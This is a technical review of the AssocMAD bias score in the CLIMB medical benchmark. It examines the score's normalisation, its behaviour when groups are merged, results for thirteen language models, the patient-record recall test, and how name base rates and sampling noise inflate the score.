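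Chinchure and colleagues describe $\mathrm{MAD}_K$ as the highest possible MAD, which would keep the normalised score between 0 and 1. That is true for two or three variants but not for more. For example, similarities of 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a MAD of 0.5, while $\mathrm{MAD}_4$ is 0.375, so the normalised score is 1.33. One score of 1 with the rest at 0 does give the highest MAD when the scores must add up to 1, as shares do, but similarities do not have to.

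The researchers chose MAD partly because it changed by only 13% when the model that describes the images made errors 18% of the time, while the standard deviation changed by 29%. However, they do not mention taking a square root when calculating the standard deviation. Taking the root roughly halves small percentage changes, so if they left it out, that could account for most of MAD's advantage.

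The measures convert as follows, with R for the relative MAD of n groups. The last column uses the worked example with eight groups.

| Measure | Value | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative MAD | R | | 0.33 |
| DivDist | R | Equal reference shares | 0.33 |
| Hoover index | R/2 | Equal weight for every group | 0.17 |
| HELM's bias measure | R/2 | Equal reference shares | 0.17 |
| Rescaled relative MAD | R / [2(1 − 1/n)] | | 0.19 |
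| Index of disparity | 100R% | Overall rate equals the mean of the groups | 33% |
| TIBET's normalised MAD | √(R / [2(1 − 1/n)]) | Scores add up to 1 | 0.44 |

### Merging groups and diagnoses

Merging groups into sets of equal size can lower the relative MAD or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Suppose each set B contains m groups, and write $\bar s_B$ for their average score. The distance of this average from the overall mean is

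$$\lvert\bar s_B-\mu\rvert=\left\lvert\frac1m\sum_{j\in B}(s_j-\mu)\right\rvert\le\frac1m\sum_{j\in B}\lvert s_j-\mu\rvert$$

because deviations with opposite signs cancel on the left but not on the right. Averaging over all the sets gives the MAD after merging on the left and the original MAD on the right. Since the sets are equally large, the overall mean does not change, and dividing both sides by it proves the result. The two scores are equal only if no set combines a group above the mean with a group below it.

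Merging groups can remove the whole disparity. This happens when White men and Black women score 3 and White women and Black men score 1, the same proportions as in the earlier four-group example. The relative MAD is 0.5 across the four groups, but zero when they are merged by race alone or by gender alone.

Some measures in use would miss such a pattern. *A Summary Measure of Health Inequalities for a Pay-for-Population Health Performance System* describes how Wisconsin's 2007 health report card applied the index of disparity to 14 groups: two by sex, three by education, four by how rural an area was and five by ethnicity. None of these groups combined two attributes. A measure that crosses sex with ethnicity, like AssocMAD's eight-group score, can detect the pattern.

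The proof requires sets of equal size. Four groups with scores of 1, 3, 3 and 3 have a relative MAD of 0.3. Merging the last three groups leaves scores of 1 and 3 and raises the relative MAD to 0.5, because the low-scoring group now makes up half of the comparison instead of a quarter. Rescaling by the maximum can also break the rule. In the worked example, merging eight groups into four raised the rescaled score from 0.19 to 0.22.

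The same argument proves the inequality stated earlier for adding up diagnosis codes. That inequality weights each code by its mean name probability, and it can fail with AssocMAD's equal weights. Suppose men and women score 30 and 10 after one code, and 1 and 1 after another. The relative MADs are 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25. The sums are 31 and 11, so the category's relative MAD is 20/42, or about 0.48, which is higher than the average.

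### Scores that should not be divided by their mean

Like DivDist, the relative MAD requires non-negative scores where zero means no association. Cosines and signed differences do not meet these requirements, and their mean can be close to zero or negative.

The four WEAT scores from the earlier example (0.10 for John, 0.06 for Paul, −0.04 for Amy and −0.08 for Lisa) have a MAD of 0.07 and a mean of 0.01. Their relative MAD would be 7, although the maximum for four groups should be 1.5. If Lisa's score were −0.12, the mean would be zero and the relative MAD would be undefined. If her score were −0.16, the mean would be −0.01 and the MAD 0.09, so the relative MAD would be −9. AssocMAD's formula would turn this into 9 because it takes absolute values after dividing, so a tester might not notice the error.

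Log probabilities, which some APIs return, cause a less obvious error. If two groups had natural log probabilities of −12 and −13, the formula would give 0.04, which looks like a small disparity. But the probabilities differ by a factor of 2.7, and their relative MAD is 0.46. A tester should convert log probabilities to probabilities before averaging the names in each group.

### Absolute and relative disparity

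The choice between MAD and relative MAD is part of a long-standing argument in public health over absolute and relative disparities. Absolute measures stay the same when every group's value changes by the same amount, as WHO's *Chapter 19. Assessing inequality using summary measures of health inequality* explains, while relative measures stay the same when every value changes by the same proportion.

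Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015) point out in *Measuring health disparities* that absolute and relative measures can move in opposite directions when rates rise or fall in all groups. For example, in data from Pearcy and Keppel, the US death rate from cardiovascular disease fell by 17.8% between 1989 and 1998, while the average distance of the ethnic groups' rates from it fell by 13.2%. The absolute disparity therefore fell, but the index of disparity rose by about 6%. Keppel and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of measure.

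Another problem with relative measures is that they can change when a researcher replaces an outcome with its complement. In 1998, 85.2% of American adults did not take moderate exercise, and the index of disparity for this outcome across three income groups was 1.9%. If the outcome is instead taking moderate exercise, which 14.8% of adults did, the index is 11.0%. The absolute distances are identical, but the divisor is much smaller in the second case.

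This choice can also reverse a trend. Keppel and colleagues compared the shares of White and Hispanic women aged 40 and over who had had a mammogram in the previous two years. The relative MADs below are calculated from their percentages.

| | 1990 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| White women with a mammogram | 52.7% | 68.0% |
| Hispanic women with a mammogram | 45.2% | 60.2% |
| Difference in percentage points | 7.5 | 7.8 |
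| Relative MAD, women with a mammogram | 0.077 | 0.061 |
| Relative MAD, women without one | 0.073 | 0.109 |

The relative disparity fell for having a mammogram and rose for not having one. Keppel and colleagues recommend expressing all health indicators as adverse outcomes, such as not having a mammogram, to keep comparisons between them consistent.

In *Race and Mortality Revisited*, Scanlan (2014) considers this recommendation arbitrary, because the same causes produce both rates. Scanlan argues that as an outcome becomes rarer, relative differences in experiencing it tend to grow, while relative differences in avoiding it tend to shrink. Suppose scores in two groups follow a bell curve, and 20% of one group and 37% of the other fail a test. If the pass mark drops until only 5% of the first group fail, about 13% of the second group will fail. The ratio of the failure rates rises from 1.85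 to 2.60, while the ratio of the pass rates falls from 1.27 to 1.09, although only the pass mark has changed.

The absolute difference does not solve this problem either, since it falls from 17 to 8 percentage points. Scanlan prefers to estimate how far apart the groups' underlying bell curves are, in standard deviations. For mammograms, the estimate was 0.19 in 1990 and 0.21 in 1998, whether one counts the women who had a mammogram or those who did not.

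The complement of a score, the probability that the model writes anything else, causes little trouble for AssocMAD because no tester would have a reason to prefer it. If two groups score 6 and 2 millionths, their relative MAD is 0.5. The complements are 0.999994 and 0.999998, with a relative MAD of 0.000002.

Scanlan's point about rare outcomes is also weaker here because of how language models compute probabilities. A model gives each possible next token a raw score, takes the exponential of that score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. If the raw scores of other tokens rise and those of the names stay the same, the sum grows and the probability of every name falls by the same factor. For names of several tokens, this assumes that the probabilities of the later tokens do not change. The MAD and the mean both fall by that factor, so the relative MAD stays the same.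 This seems a stronger reason for dividing by the mean than making small numbers easier to read.

An absolute measure is still useful for estimating how often a disparity would show up in a model's replies. A relative MAD of 0.5 could reflect probabilities of 30% and 10%, or of 3 in a billion and 1 in a billion, and only the first difference would be visible to users. Publishing the undivided MAD next to AssocMAD would let readers distinguish these cases and would require no further runs of the model.

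## What the score showed in thirteen language models

Zhang and colleagues computed AssocMAD for thirteen open-weight models from two families, Mistral AI's Mistral and Meta's LLaMA. Nine are general-purpose models, and four are versions that other developers trained further on medical text. Newer generations have since replaced all of them, so the 2024 results are not a guide to current models, but they do show how the score behaves in practice.

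BioMistral DARE is Mistral Instruct v0.1 trained further on medical research papers, then merged with the original model. Meditron is LLaMA2 7B trained further on medical articles. Asclepius is LLaMA2 7B trained on questions and answers that its developers generated from patients' case reports, and OpenBioLLM is LLaMA3 8B trained on medical instructions. The scores below leave out the 3,645 diagnoses that only one sex can have. Size is the number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training.

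| Model | Size (billions) | Full codes | Chapters | Average of five levels | Sex only | Ethnicity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct v0.1 | 7 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| BioMistral DARE (medical) | 7 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Mistral Instruct v0.1 | 46.7 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Mistral Instruct v0.2 | 7 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
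| Mistral Instruct v0.3 | 7 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA2 Chat | 7 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Meditron (medical) | 7 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Asclepius (medical) | 7 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| LLaMA2 Chat | 13 | 1.09 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA2 Chat | 70 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| LLaMA3 Instruct | 8 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
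| OpenBioLLM (medical) | 8 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| LLaMA3 Instruct | 70 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Mistral Instruct v0.2 and Meditron have the lowest average score, 0.20. This means a group's names are, on average, 20% more or less probable than the mean, and a tenth of the total probability would have to move between groups to make them equal. For LLaMA2 Chat 13B, which averages 0.97, almost half would have to move.

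Zhang and colleagues expected an unbiased model to score close to zero. That seems too strict, because many conditions that affect both sexes are more common in one. The researchers allow for this in their test on patient records, where they expect a model to react slightly to sex and ethnicity as possible causes of disease.

### Size and medical training

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a larger model is not necessarily less biased and may be more biased. In three comparisons, the average score rose with size, from 0.29 to 0.54 for Mistral v0.1, from 0.77 to 0.97 between the two smaller LLaMA2 models, and from 0.36 to 0.49 for LLaMA3. But they do not discuss LLaMA2 70B, which scored 0.45, well below both smaller versions (though above the 7B version when the test uses only one or two names per group). The two Mistral models also differ in design as well as size, because the larger one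 uses only some of its parameters for each token. Size alone therefore does not appear to predict the score.

Later work with a different test also found no steady trend with model size. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, gave medical versions of the two-group word association prompt to six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The mean bias score was 0.22 for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), 0.37–0.38 for the 4 and 8 billion models, and 0.34 for the largest (32 billion).

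The effect of medical training was just as mixed. OpenBioLLM scored higher than its base model (0.55 against 0.36), as did BioMistral (0.32 against 0.29). Asclepius (0.67) and Meditron (0.20) scored lower than LLaMA2 Chat 7B (0.77). Zhang and colleagues suggest that some medical texts contain incorrect associations, but they did not examine the texts. They describe Meditron and Asclepius as built on LLaMA2 7B, yet compare them with the Chat version, which Meta had trained further for conversation. Meditron's much lower score could therefore be due as much to the lack of chat training as to training on medical articles.

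### Scores at broader diagnosis levels

Twelve of the thirteen models score lower for chapters than for full codes. Asclepius instead rises from 0.65 to 0.70, although Zhang and colleagues say that every model has a lower score at broader levels. Cancellation between codes tends to lower the score by itself, so the lower scores are no evidence that the models treat broad classes of disease more fairly.

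The size of the drop is more informative. Mistral Instruct v0.1 7B falls from 0.55 to 0.15, which suggests that it favours different groups after different diagnoses. LLaMA3 8B falls only from 0.38 to 0.34, so it probably favours the same groups' names after most diagnoses. This reading is rough because the sums also give more weight to codes that make the names more probable.

Averaging the five levels can hide bias in individual diagnoses. Mistral Instruct v0.1 7B looks less biased than LLaMA3 8B on average (0.29 against 0.36), but it scores worse on full codes (0.55 against 0.38). A hospital that wants to know how a model treats asthma patients should look at the scores for full codes.

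### Sex and ethnicity

In eleven of the thirteen models, the published score is higher for ethnicity than for sex. For LLaMA2 Chat 13B, it is 0.64 for ethnicity and 0.53 for sex. But the highest possible score is 1.5 for ethnicity, which has four groups, and 1 for sex, which has two. Dividing each score by its maximum gives 0.43 for ethnicity and 0.53 for sex, so this model is closer to the worst case for sex than for ethnicity.

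By the same calculation, the score for sex is higher in eleven models, all except LLaMA2 Chat 7B and OpenBioLLM. Dividing by the maximum has its own drawbacks, so this does not prove that sex matters more, but the published figures are not enough to determine which disparity is larger.

Comparisons within one column avoid this difficulty. LLaMA2 13B and 7B have the same score for ethnicity, 0.64, while the score for sex rises from 0.39 to 0.53. OpenBioLLM scores about the same as its base model for sex (0.19 against 0.17) but much higher for ethnicity (0.45 against 0.19).

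### The test on patient records

CLIMB also tests for extrinsic bias, meaning bias in how well a model performs a task. Here, the model reads a hospital admission record and lists the patient's diagnoses. Zhang and colleagues took 199 real, anonymised records of White men whose insurance was neither Medicaid nor Medicare, the two large public programmes in the US. They then changed one attribute at a time: the sex to female, the ethnicity to Black, Hispanic or Asian, or the insurance to one of the public programmes. When they changed the sex, they also changed pronouns and titles such as "Mr".

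A program matched each diagnosis in the model's answer to the ICD-10-CM code with the most similar description. The measure is recall, the percentage of the patient's recorded diagnoses that the model finds, averaged over the diagnosis levels. Each result is also averaged over two prompts, one that puts the demographic details before the clinical notes and one that puts them after. The table gives the original recall for seven of the models and the change in percentage points after each edit.

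| Model | Original recall (%) | Female | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Medicaid | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct v0.2 7B | 34.35 | −2.74 | −0.58 | −0.56 | −0.81 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| BioMistral DARE | 20.34 | −4.30 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.46 | +1.61 | +0.27 |
| LLaMA2 Chat 13B | 28.66 | −0.59 | +0.52 | −0.16 | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.27 |
| LLaMA3 Instruct 70B | 47.80 | +0.39 | +0.03 | +0.19 | +0.30 | +0.08 | +0.09 |
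| Meditron | 1.38 | +0.54 | +0.38 | +0.38 | +0.38 | +0.45 | +0.49 |
| Asclepius | 3.35 | −2.14 | −2.09 | −2.01 | −2.04 | +1.54 | +1.91 |
| OpenBioLLM | 5.15 | −4.90 | −5.11 | −5.11 | −5.10 | +1.09 | +1.48 |

Recall dropped for patients described as female in eleven of the thirteen models, the clearest pattern in the results. Changing ethnicity or insurance had mixed effects. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the changes are not statistically significant, though they call them "critical evidence" of bias. If the models were independent, a split of at least eleven to two in either direction would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But all thirteen were tested on the same 199 records, and several are versions of one another, so their results are not independent.

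Some drop in recall is expected, because 23.6% of the records include at least one diagnosis specific to one sex, and diagnosing a woman with prostate disease would usually be a mistake. But six of the eleven models lost more recall on the other records, where changing the sex should matter less. Mistral Instruct v0.1 7B, for example, lost 3.93 points on the other records and 1.49 on the sex-specific ones.

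These losses could reflect bias against women, or they could result from the editing. Zhang and colleagues left other details, such as body measurements, unchanged, so the notes may still fit a man better. Changing women's records to men's would help separate the two explanations. If recall fell there too, the editing would be the more likely cause.

The results for three of the medical models are hard to interpret. Meditron found only 1.38% of the diagnoses. Its recall rose by 0.54 points for female patients, a 39% increase that amounts to about one more diagnosis in every 185. OpenBioLLM lost nearly all its recall when the ethnicity changed to any of the three alternatives, yet gained some when the insurance changed. Asclepius lost about two points whether the patient was changed to female, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Such uniform changes look more like a technical fault, perhaps in how the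 models formatted their answers, than like three or four separate biases of the same size. Zhang and colleagues conclude that medical models are more sensitive to demographic information, but most of the large percentage changes behind this conclusion come from models that could barely do the task.

The benchmark contains both kinds of test, so its figures allow a rough check of whether AssocMAD tracks performance. Zhang and colleagues do not report a correlation, but it can be calculated from their tables. Across the thirteen models, the rank correlation between the AssocMAD for sex and the size of the change in recall for female patients is −0.36. Without the three models that had recall below 6%, it is −0.55. For ethnicity, using the average size of the three changes, the correlation is −0.01.

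AssocMAD therefore did not identify the models whose diagnoses changed most. LLaMA2 Chat 13B had the highest score and lost 0.59 points of recall for female patients, while BioMistral had a fairly low score and lost 4.30. The negative correlations are not significant, so they do not show that a high score protects against bias. The changes in recall are so noisy that a real link could easily go unnoticed.

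### Do association scores predict behaviour?

Research on word vectors suggests that whether bias scores correlate with bias in applications depends heavily on whether the two tests cover the same associations. A 2021 study by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that WEAT scores usually do not correlate with bias in applications. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, noticed that the 2021 study had often compared different biases, such as associations between sex and school subjects with a task about sex and occupations.

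In that task, a system must decide whether a pronoun such as "he" refers to, for example, the physician or the secretary in a sentence. The measure of bias is how much better the system does when the answer fits the stereotype. Katô and Miyao created 45 sets of word vectors with different amounts of bias and ran WEAT with the occupations from the task. The rank correlations between WEAT and the task were between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with between −0.22 and 0.11 for the standard WEAT lists.

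This result is less general than it looks. Katô and Miyao varied the bias by altering the vectors using the same occupations and close neighbours of those words, so the WEAT scores and the task results were both likely to change. In a second task, hate speech detection, matching the words did not help much, and the correlations stayed between −0.23 and 0.33.

*Bias after Prompting* (2025) also attributes earlier null results partly to mismatched measures. It reports that bias in pre-trained language models can carry over to tasks when researchers use the same metric for both. CLIMB's two tests use different metrics, as AssocMAD compares name probabilities and the test on records compares recall.

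The strongest evidence that associations predict decisions in a language model comes from Bai and colleagues, who closely matched their association and decision tests. GPT-4 first assigned words to two names or groups, then made a related decision, such as which of Julia and Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. For each unit on the association scale, the odds of a discriminatory decision rose by a factor of 2.68. If the chance of such a decision were 50% when the words were split evenly, it would be about 73% when they were split entirely along stereotypical lines.

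GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so it may partly have been staying consistent with its earlier answer. Bai and colleagues also point out that the decision tasks mirror the association test, so the result may apply less well to real decisions. GPT-4 showed less bias when they asked it about one person at a time instead of asking it to choose between two. Across the eight models, larger ones tended to have stronger associations, but decision bias seemed unrelated to size.

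Jia and colleagues repeated this analysis with medical prompts and say in their abstract that stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices. But the odds ratios in their results, 0.055 for gender and 0.166 for race, mean that discriminatory choices became much less likely as the association score rose. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this later in the paper and suggest that obvious bias triggers the models' safety training. They did not test that explanation, and a variable coded in the wrong direction would produce the same odds ratios.

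The averages by topic do not show a simple link between association score and decision bias either. Socioeconomic status had a mean association score of 0.56 but the lowest decision bias, 0.12. Religion had a low association score, 0.18, and the highest decision bias, 0.40.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) found strong associations in more recent models, but almost no effect on decisions. It tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Chilean surnames that signal high or ordinary social status. In the association test, each model divided 100 points among possible universities or types of school for each surname. Elite surnames got 6 to 62 more points for high-status outcomes than common ones did, and the difference was significant in seven models.

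The same models then scored applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The applications were identical except for the name. For five models, any effect of an elite surname was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The results for the other three were less conclusive, but none showed a clear advantage. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, at 62 points, but its decisions differed by only 0.01 points.

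Across eight models, the correlation between association and decision effect was 0.20 (p = 0.63). That is too few models to estimate the correlation well, and a 95% interval calculated from these figures runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. The applications also contained plenty of relevant evidence, so the models had little need to rely on a surname. Still, the individual results show that a strong association need not affect a decision.

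Association scores can also change without any change in training. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* compared word association scores with and without step-by-step reasoning:

| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1) | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.519 | 0.491 |
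| Meta (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The drops for OpenAI and Anthropic are large, though the OpenAI figures come from two different models. Reasoning did not significantly reduce associations that had nothing to do with social groups, such as the negative tone of the word *cause*. Reasoning may therefore let models apply what they learned about stereotypes in safety training. AssocMAD would miss this effect because it uses the probability of a name immediately after the prompt, before any reasoning. Whether lower scores lead to fairer decisions is still unknown.

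### Clinical answers from newer models

A more direct approach is to change the patient's demographic details and check whether the model's clinical answer changes. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, did this with 150 questions from American medical licensing exams. To each question they added one of six patient descriptions, covering both sexes and three ethnic groups, and compared the answers with those to the original question. Across six models, 20.3% of the answers changed. The rate was lowest for Google's medical model MedGemma 27B, at 16.0%, and highest for OpenBioLLM 8B, which also appears in CLIMB, at 59.3%.

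These figures probably overstate the effect of sex and ethnicity. When the program did not recognise a patient description at the start of a question, it made the patient 45 years old. One prompt therefore introduced a 45-year-old White man and then described a 25-year-old woman. The medical models also ran with some randomness, so they could have given different answers to an unchanged question. Purkayastha and colleagues do not compare the changes in answers with the rate expected from randomness alone.

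*Instability Floors* (2026) explains why the comparison matters. Suppose a model recommends a treatment with probability p for one description of a patient and q for another. If the two answers are independent, the chance that they differ is

$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)=\frac{2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)}{2}+(p-q)^2$$

The first term on the right is the floor, the average chance that the model gives different answers when the same prompt runs twice. Only the second term depends on the difference between the patients. For example, if the model recommends the treatment 60% of the time for men and 40% of the time for women, its answers differ in 52% of pairs. The floor is 48%, so a serious disparity adds only four points. Conversely, a model with no disparity can have a high rate of changed answers.

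Young and Matthews (2026) measured this floor in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* and found no consistent bias. In the larger of their two studies, 17 models assessed patients in pain and decided whether to prescribe opioids. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some were tested with several settings. The cases covered the same eight combinations of sex and ethnicity as CLIMB, either stated outright or signalled only by a name. Young and Matthews compared each group with White men.

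After correction for the number of tests, none of the 1,386 comparisons was significant. Every difference in rated pain was equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The results for opioids were less precise, and the smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Young and Matthews found much larger differences between models and settings than between patients. The White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration.

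## Name popularity and sampling noise

A model can have a high AssocMAD without linking a diagnosis such as asthma to any ethnicity or other group. The score also rises if the model assigns higher probability to certain names after every prompt, or if the five names for one group happen to be more probable than the five for another.

### Names a model prefers after any prompt

Suppose a model's scores for the eight groups don't depend on the diagnosis and are always those from the earlier worked example: 6, 4, 2, 2, 3, 3, 2 and 2 millionths. Every diagnosis then has a relative MAD of 0.33, so the AssocMAD is also 0.33, and it would be the same for prompts about the weather.

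Dividing by the mean does not remove this effect. Write $b_g$ for the average base rate of a group's names, and suppose that diagnosis d makes all names more or less probable by the same factor $a_d$. The association score is then $s(d,g)=a_d b_g$, and with $\bar b$ for the mean of the base rates,

$$\frac1n\sum_g\left\lvert\frac{a_d b_g-a_d\bar b}{a_d\bar b}\right\rvert=\frac1n\sum_g\left\lvert\frac{b_g}{\bar b}-1\right\rvert$$

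The factor cancels, so every diagnosis gets the same score. Adding up codes into categories or chapters doesn't change the score either, which fits LLaMA3 8B's nearly constant scores across the five levels.

Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five small open-weight models 30 fill-in-the-blank sentences and asked which of two first names fitted each one better. Across 300,000 answers, the order of the names affected the models' choices most, followed by gender, age, popularity and race. The models leaned towards female names, names common in the 1980s, and popular names. Male names had lower odds of being chosen, by a factor of 1.28 to 2.20 depending on the model. Bhetwal and colleagues also conclude that all the models favour names associated with White people, but this effect was small, and in their regression it was slightly reversed for two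 of the five.

These preferences varied with the sentence. They also come from a choice between two names in the prompt, so they may differ from the base rates behind AssocMAD.

*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024), a medical benchmark, found something similar with group labels in place of names. It used ten templates, such as "[Disease] patients are usually [Demographic Group] in America", to rank six ethnic groups for each of 89 diseases. In two families of models, Pythia and Mamba, Pacific Islanders ranked last and Hispanic people second from last for almost every disease. A preference among the labels that did not depend on the disease would produce this pattern. For the 15 diseases with good US figures, the models' rankings had almost no correlation with how common the diseases are in each group.

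### Sex-specific diagnoses as a check

Such preferences may show up in CLIMB's results for sex-specific diagnoses. For each model, Zhang and colleagues report how often the correct sex has the higher association score. The last column is the sum of the two rates.

| Model | Female-only diagnoses | Male-only diagnoses | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct v0.1 7B | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| BioMistral DARE | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
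| Mistral Instruct v0.1 46.7B | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Instruct v0.2 7B | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Mistral Instruct v0.3 7B | 0.63 | 0.53 | 1.16 |
| LLaMA2 Chat 7B | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Meditron | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Asclepius | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LLaMA2 Chat 13B | 0.94 | 0.14 | 1.08 |
| LLaMA2 Chat 70B | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| LLaMA3 Instruct 8B | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| OpenBioLLM | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
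| LLaMA3 Instruct 70B | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.78 |

If a model's choice between male and female names doesn't depend on which sex a diagnosis affects, it prefers female names for the same share, f, of female-only and male-only diagnoses. It is then correct for f of the female-only diagnoses and 1 − f of the male-only ones, so the two accuracies add up to 1. For a model that always preferred names of the correct sex, they would add up to 2.

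Nine of the thirteen sums are within 0.08 of 1. LLaMA2 7B and Asclepius preferred male names almost every time, even after diagnoses that only women can have. Mistral v0.3 did best, but it still preferred female names after 47% of male-only diagnoses, compared with 63% of female-only ones.

The three models from the LLaMA3 family have sums well below 1. LLaMA3 8B preferred female names after 97% of male-only diagnoses but only 80% of female-only ones, so the diagnosis affected its choice of names in the wrong direction. This may be due to other differences in wording between the two lists of diagnoses, since many female-only codes describe pregnancy or childbirth.

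Zhang and colleagues suggest that male and female scores usually differ only slightly. In their view, the models fail to recognise these diagnoses as sex-specific and do not strongly prefer the opposite sex. The sums are consistent with a failure to recognise the diagnoses as sex-specific. But small random differences would put both rates near 0.5, whereas rates of 0.00 and 0.99 require a consistent preference. That preference could also be large. On the other diagnoses, LLaMA2 7B has a sex-only score of 0.39, which means one sex's names are more than twice as probable as the other's.

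The measure records only which sex scores higher, so a sum of 1 does not prove that the diagnosis has no effect on the model. Suppose male names are four times as probable as female names after a neutral prompt, and twice as probable after "cervical cancer". The diagnosis has shifted the model towards female names, but the measure still counts its answer as wrong. These results therefore show that base rates often decide which sex scores higher, but not how much the diagnosis changes the probabilities.

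### Why noise raises the mean absolute deviation

The other source of high scores is noise from the choice of names, since another five names would give a group a different average. These chance differences do not cancel in the MAD, because it averages absolute deviations.

For example, suppose two groups each have a true score of 3, but the choice of names makes each group's measured score either 2 or 4 with equal probability. The measured scores are equal half the time, giving a MAD of 0, and differ by 2 the other half, giving a MAD of 1. The average MAD is therefore 0.5, although the true MAD is 0.

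Lum and colleagues prove the general result with Jensen's inequality, which for absolute values means that the average of |X| is at least as large as the absolute value of the average of X. Let $Y_g$ be the measured score of group g, $\mu_g$ its true score, and $\bar Y$ and $\bar\mu$ the means across the groups. With E for the average over repeated samples,

$$\mathbb E\,\lvert Y_g-\bar Y\rvert\;\ge\;\lvert\mathbb E[Y_g-\bar Y]\rvert=\lvert\mu_g-\bar\mu\rvert$$

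Averaging over the groups gives the expected MAD on the left and the true MAD on the right. Lum and colleagues write the inequality as strict, but the two sides are equal if noise never moves a group across the mean. If the true scores in the example were 3 and 9, the measured MAD would average 3, which is the true value. The statistical bias is therefore worst when the groups hardly differ, which is also when a false alarm does the most harm.

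In simulations, they divided 5,000 people into 5 to 150 equal groups and measured how a classifier's performance varied across them. MAD and the five other measures they tested were all too high on average. The excess grew with the number of groups, because each group had fewer people. If the true accuracy is 90% in every group, the normal approximation explained below gives an expected MAD of about 0.007 for 5 groups and 0.04 for 150.

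For MAD there is no simple formula for the excess, but for the variance there is. With K groups and an estimated standard error $\hat\sigma_g$ for each group's score, the corrected variance is

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_g (Y_g-\bar Y)^2-\frac1K\sum_g\hat\sigma_g^2$$

The first term is the ordinary variance between groups, and the second is the part expected from noise. If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero. William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954 for a different purpose.

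The correction is easy to apply to a diagnosis in CLIMB. In the worked example, the eight scores have a variance of 14/7 = 2. If the five names within each group have a standard deviation of 3 millionths, the squared standard error of each group's average is 3²/5 = 1.8. Subtracting this leaves a corrected variance of 0.2, so noise would account for nine tenths of the variance between groups.

An uncertainty range needs a further correction because the usual method, the bootstrap, redraws the data many times with replacement, which adds noise. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract nearly twice as much for each redrawn sample. They tested this with 100 groups and 1,000 repetitions. When the groups had no real differences, the 95% ranges from the ordinary and once-corrected variances never contained the true value of zero, while the double-corrected ranges contained it more than 99% of the time.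 When equally large groups had real differences, the ranges contained the true value in 15% of cases with the ordinary variance, 68% with one correction and 95% with the double correction.

The correction can change a conclusion about real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on US census records from 1994 to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared five racial groups and eight age groups, the smallest of which made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people. Measured by the ordinary variance, the share of high earners that the classifier identified differed significantly by both race and age. With the double correction, neither variance was significantly different from zero.

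### The score expected by chance

To estimate the AssocMAD that chance alone would produce, suppose n groups of k names are all drawn from a single population, so the group labels are arbitrary. Let m be the mean probability of a name and c the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

A single name has variance $c^2m^2$, so the average of k names has variance $c^2m^2/k$. Subtracting the mean of all groups, which includes the group itself, reduces the variance by a factor of (n − 1)/n. If the deviation follows a normal distribution, its average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.8$ times its standard deviation. Dividing by m gives

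$$R_0\approx0.8\,c\,\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{nk}}$$

With eight groups of five names, an unbiased model would score about 0.8 × √(7/40) ≈ 0.33 if c = 1, meaning that the standard deviation of the names' probabilities equals their mean. Mistral v0.2 and Meditron score no higher than this on full codes, at 0.33 and 0.30. Whether chance explains their scores depends on c, which Zhang and colleagues do not report.

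The formula assumes that group averages are roughly normal and that the overall mean is close to m. These assumptions may not hold, because name probabilities are probably skewed, with a few popular names far above the rest. For a strongly skewed exponential distribution with c = 1, the exact expected score with five names per group is 0.33, the same as the formula gives. With one name per group, the exact score is 0.69 and the formula gives 0.75. For much larger values of c, the formula can exceed the maximum score of 1.75 and is no longer usable.

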